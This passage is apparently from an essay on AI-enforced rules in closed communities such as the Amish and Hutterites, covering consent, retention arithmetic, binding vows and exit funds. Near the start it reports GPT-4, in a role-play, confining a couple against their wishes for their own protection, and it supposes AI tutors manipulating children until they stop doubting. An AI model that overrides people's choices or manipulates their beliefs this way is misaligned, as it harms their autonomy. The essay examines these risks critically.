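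An AI enforcer might also restrict people for their own good. He, Nadeem and their colleagues describe a conversation in which GPT-4 played a robot elevator operator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids letting humans come to harm. In the role-play, a couple asked for the lobby during a lockdown against a deadly virus, and GPT-4 shut the doors and kept them inside, letting them out only later. If a church taught that leaving leads to hell and gave its AI a duty to prevent harm, the AI could likewise stop members from leaving, even if the church never forbade it.

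Shaping children's values is the hardest design to judge, because it could leave every option open. Young adults could have full information, money, a job offer and a vote, and still all stay. If the AI had shaped them to want this, we could learn almost nothing about the community from their agreement.

Ordinary parents also shape what their children want, but they do it imperfectly, and a child can compare their claims with experience, argue with them and reach another conclusion. About 15 percent of Amish children do something like this. One useful test is whether the child would have reached the same conclusion however badly the community treated its members. An AI tutor that taught algebra and scripture and answered questions honestly would be ordinary upbringing with a better teacher, but one that tried thousands of approaches on a child until the child stopped doubting would not be,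 even though the lessons might look alike.

### Two communities that keep 95 percent

Suppose two communities each raise 1,000 young people, and 950 of them become members. In the open community, anyone who wants to leave gets money and help and keeps in touch with family, so nine in ten of those who want to leave do so. In the closed community, nobody can leave by choice, and the elders expelled the other 50.

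The number who stay depends on how many want to leave, but only in the open community.

| Young people who want to leave | Stay in the open community | Stay in the closed community |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 950 | 950 |
| 200 | 820 | 950 |
| 500 | 550 | 950 |

If 950 of the 1,000 young people stay in the open community, about 56 wanted to leave (50 ÷ 0.9), and 50 of them did. If half had wanted to leave, only about 550 would have stayed. In the closed community, 950 would have stayed whether 56 or 500 wanted to leave, so the figure is evidence of consent only in the open community.

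Real enclaves fall between these extremes. If nobody is expelled, the calculation is

share who want to leave = share who leave ÷ share of would-be leavers who manage it

About 15 percent of Amish children leave. If nine in ten of those who want to leave do so, about 17 percent want to. If only half do, 30 percent want to, and if only a quarter do, 60 percent want to. Nobody seems to have measured how many of those who want to leave succeed, so an 85 percent retention rate is consistent with a contented community or one where most young people would rather be elsewhere. The second seems unlikely, given how many Amish people defend their way of life, but the retention rate alone can't rule it out.

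An outside fund could test whether members stay voluntarily by paying a year's living costs to anyone who leaves. If departures rose from 15 to 17 percent, most of those who had stayed probably wanted to, but a rise to 40 percent would mean that many had stayed because they couldn't afford to go. The test would somewhat overstate discontent, since the money would also tempt some people who were happy enough.

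Even the open community's figure would be misleading if an AI had designed what its children want. It would still show that they want to stay, but not that they had ever been free to want anything else.

### The case for letting people bind themselves

The strict reading of these tests may be unfair to people who want to bind themselves. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) note that religions and constitutions last for centuries partly because people can copy their key texts unchanged. They expect advanced AI to allow much more binding commitments that last indefinitely. A monk who takes perpetual vows wants to give up some of his future choices. If 150 adults unanimously asked an AI to hold them to their Ordnung, they would be doing much the same thing with a more reliable enforcer.

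That defense applies to the 150 but not to their grandchildren, who never agreed to the arrangement. Constitutions also bind people who were not alive to approve them, but later generations can usually amend them. Monks can ask to be released even from perpetual vows. An AI-enforced commitment could include a procedure for amendment and a judge whose rulings on requests to leave bind the enforcer.

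Short terms are another safeguard. MacAskill suggests that a convention could write a constitution for one year and then renegotiate it, much as monks take temporary vows before perpetual ones. Jacob Watts, a commenter on his post, warned that longer and longer terms could gradually lead to lock-in. An enclave could cap terms at perhaps 20 years so that each generation would vote at least once.

AI could also make leaving easier. It could explain outside life to a young woman in Low German, find her a room and a course, and hold money for her that her relatives can't touch. The techniques that keep a rule from changing could stop elders from abolishing this service. If two people left a colony of 100 adults each year with $30,000 each, the colony would pay $60,000 a year, or $600 per adult. A large Hutterite farm could easily pay that, but a poor Mennonite colony might not be able to.

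Kukathas raised a similar worry about Nozick's proposal that a small state protect the right to leave. He thought the taxes this required might destroy communities that produce little surplus, according to Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*. If the host society paid instead, poor colonies would survive, but somebody would still have to decide how much help is enough.

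Existing enclaves already fail some of the tests without AI. A Hutterite who leaves has no right to any property, women in many Hutterite colonies have no vote, and girls in the strictest Mennonite colonies in Bolivia learn little about the world outside. A community with an AI filter at its border and a guaranteed exit fund would be freer than these.

People in strict communities have some of their freedom because the rules are poorly enforced. Teenagers in the older Mennonite colonies hide smartphones from their parents, and some of them end up in liberal colonies such as Campo Chihuahua. An AI that enforced the existing rules perfectly would find the phones, reducing the teenagers' freedom without adding any new rules.
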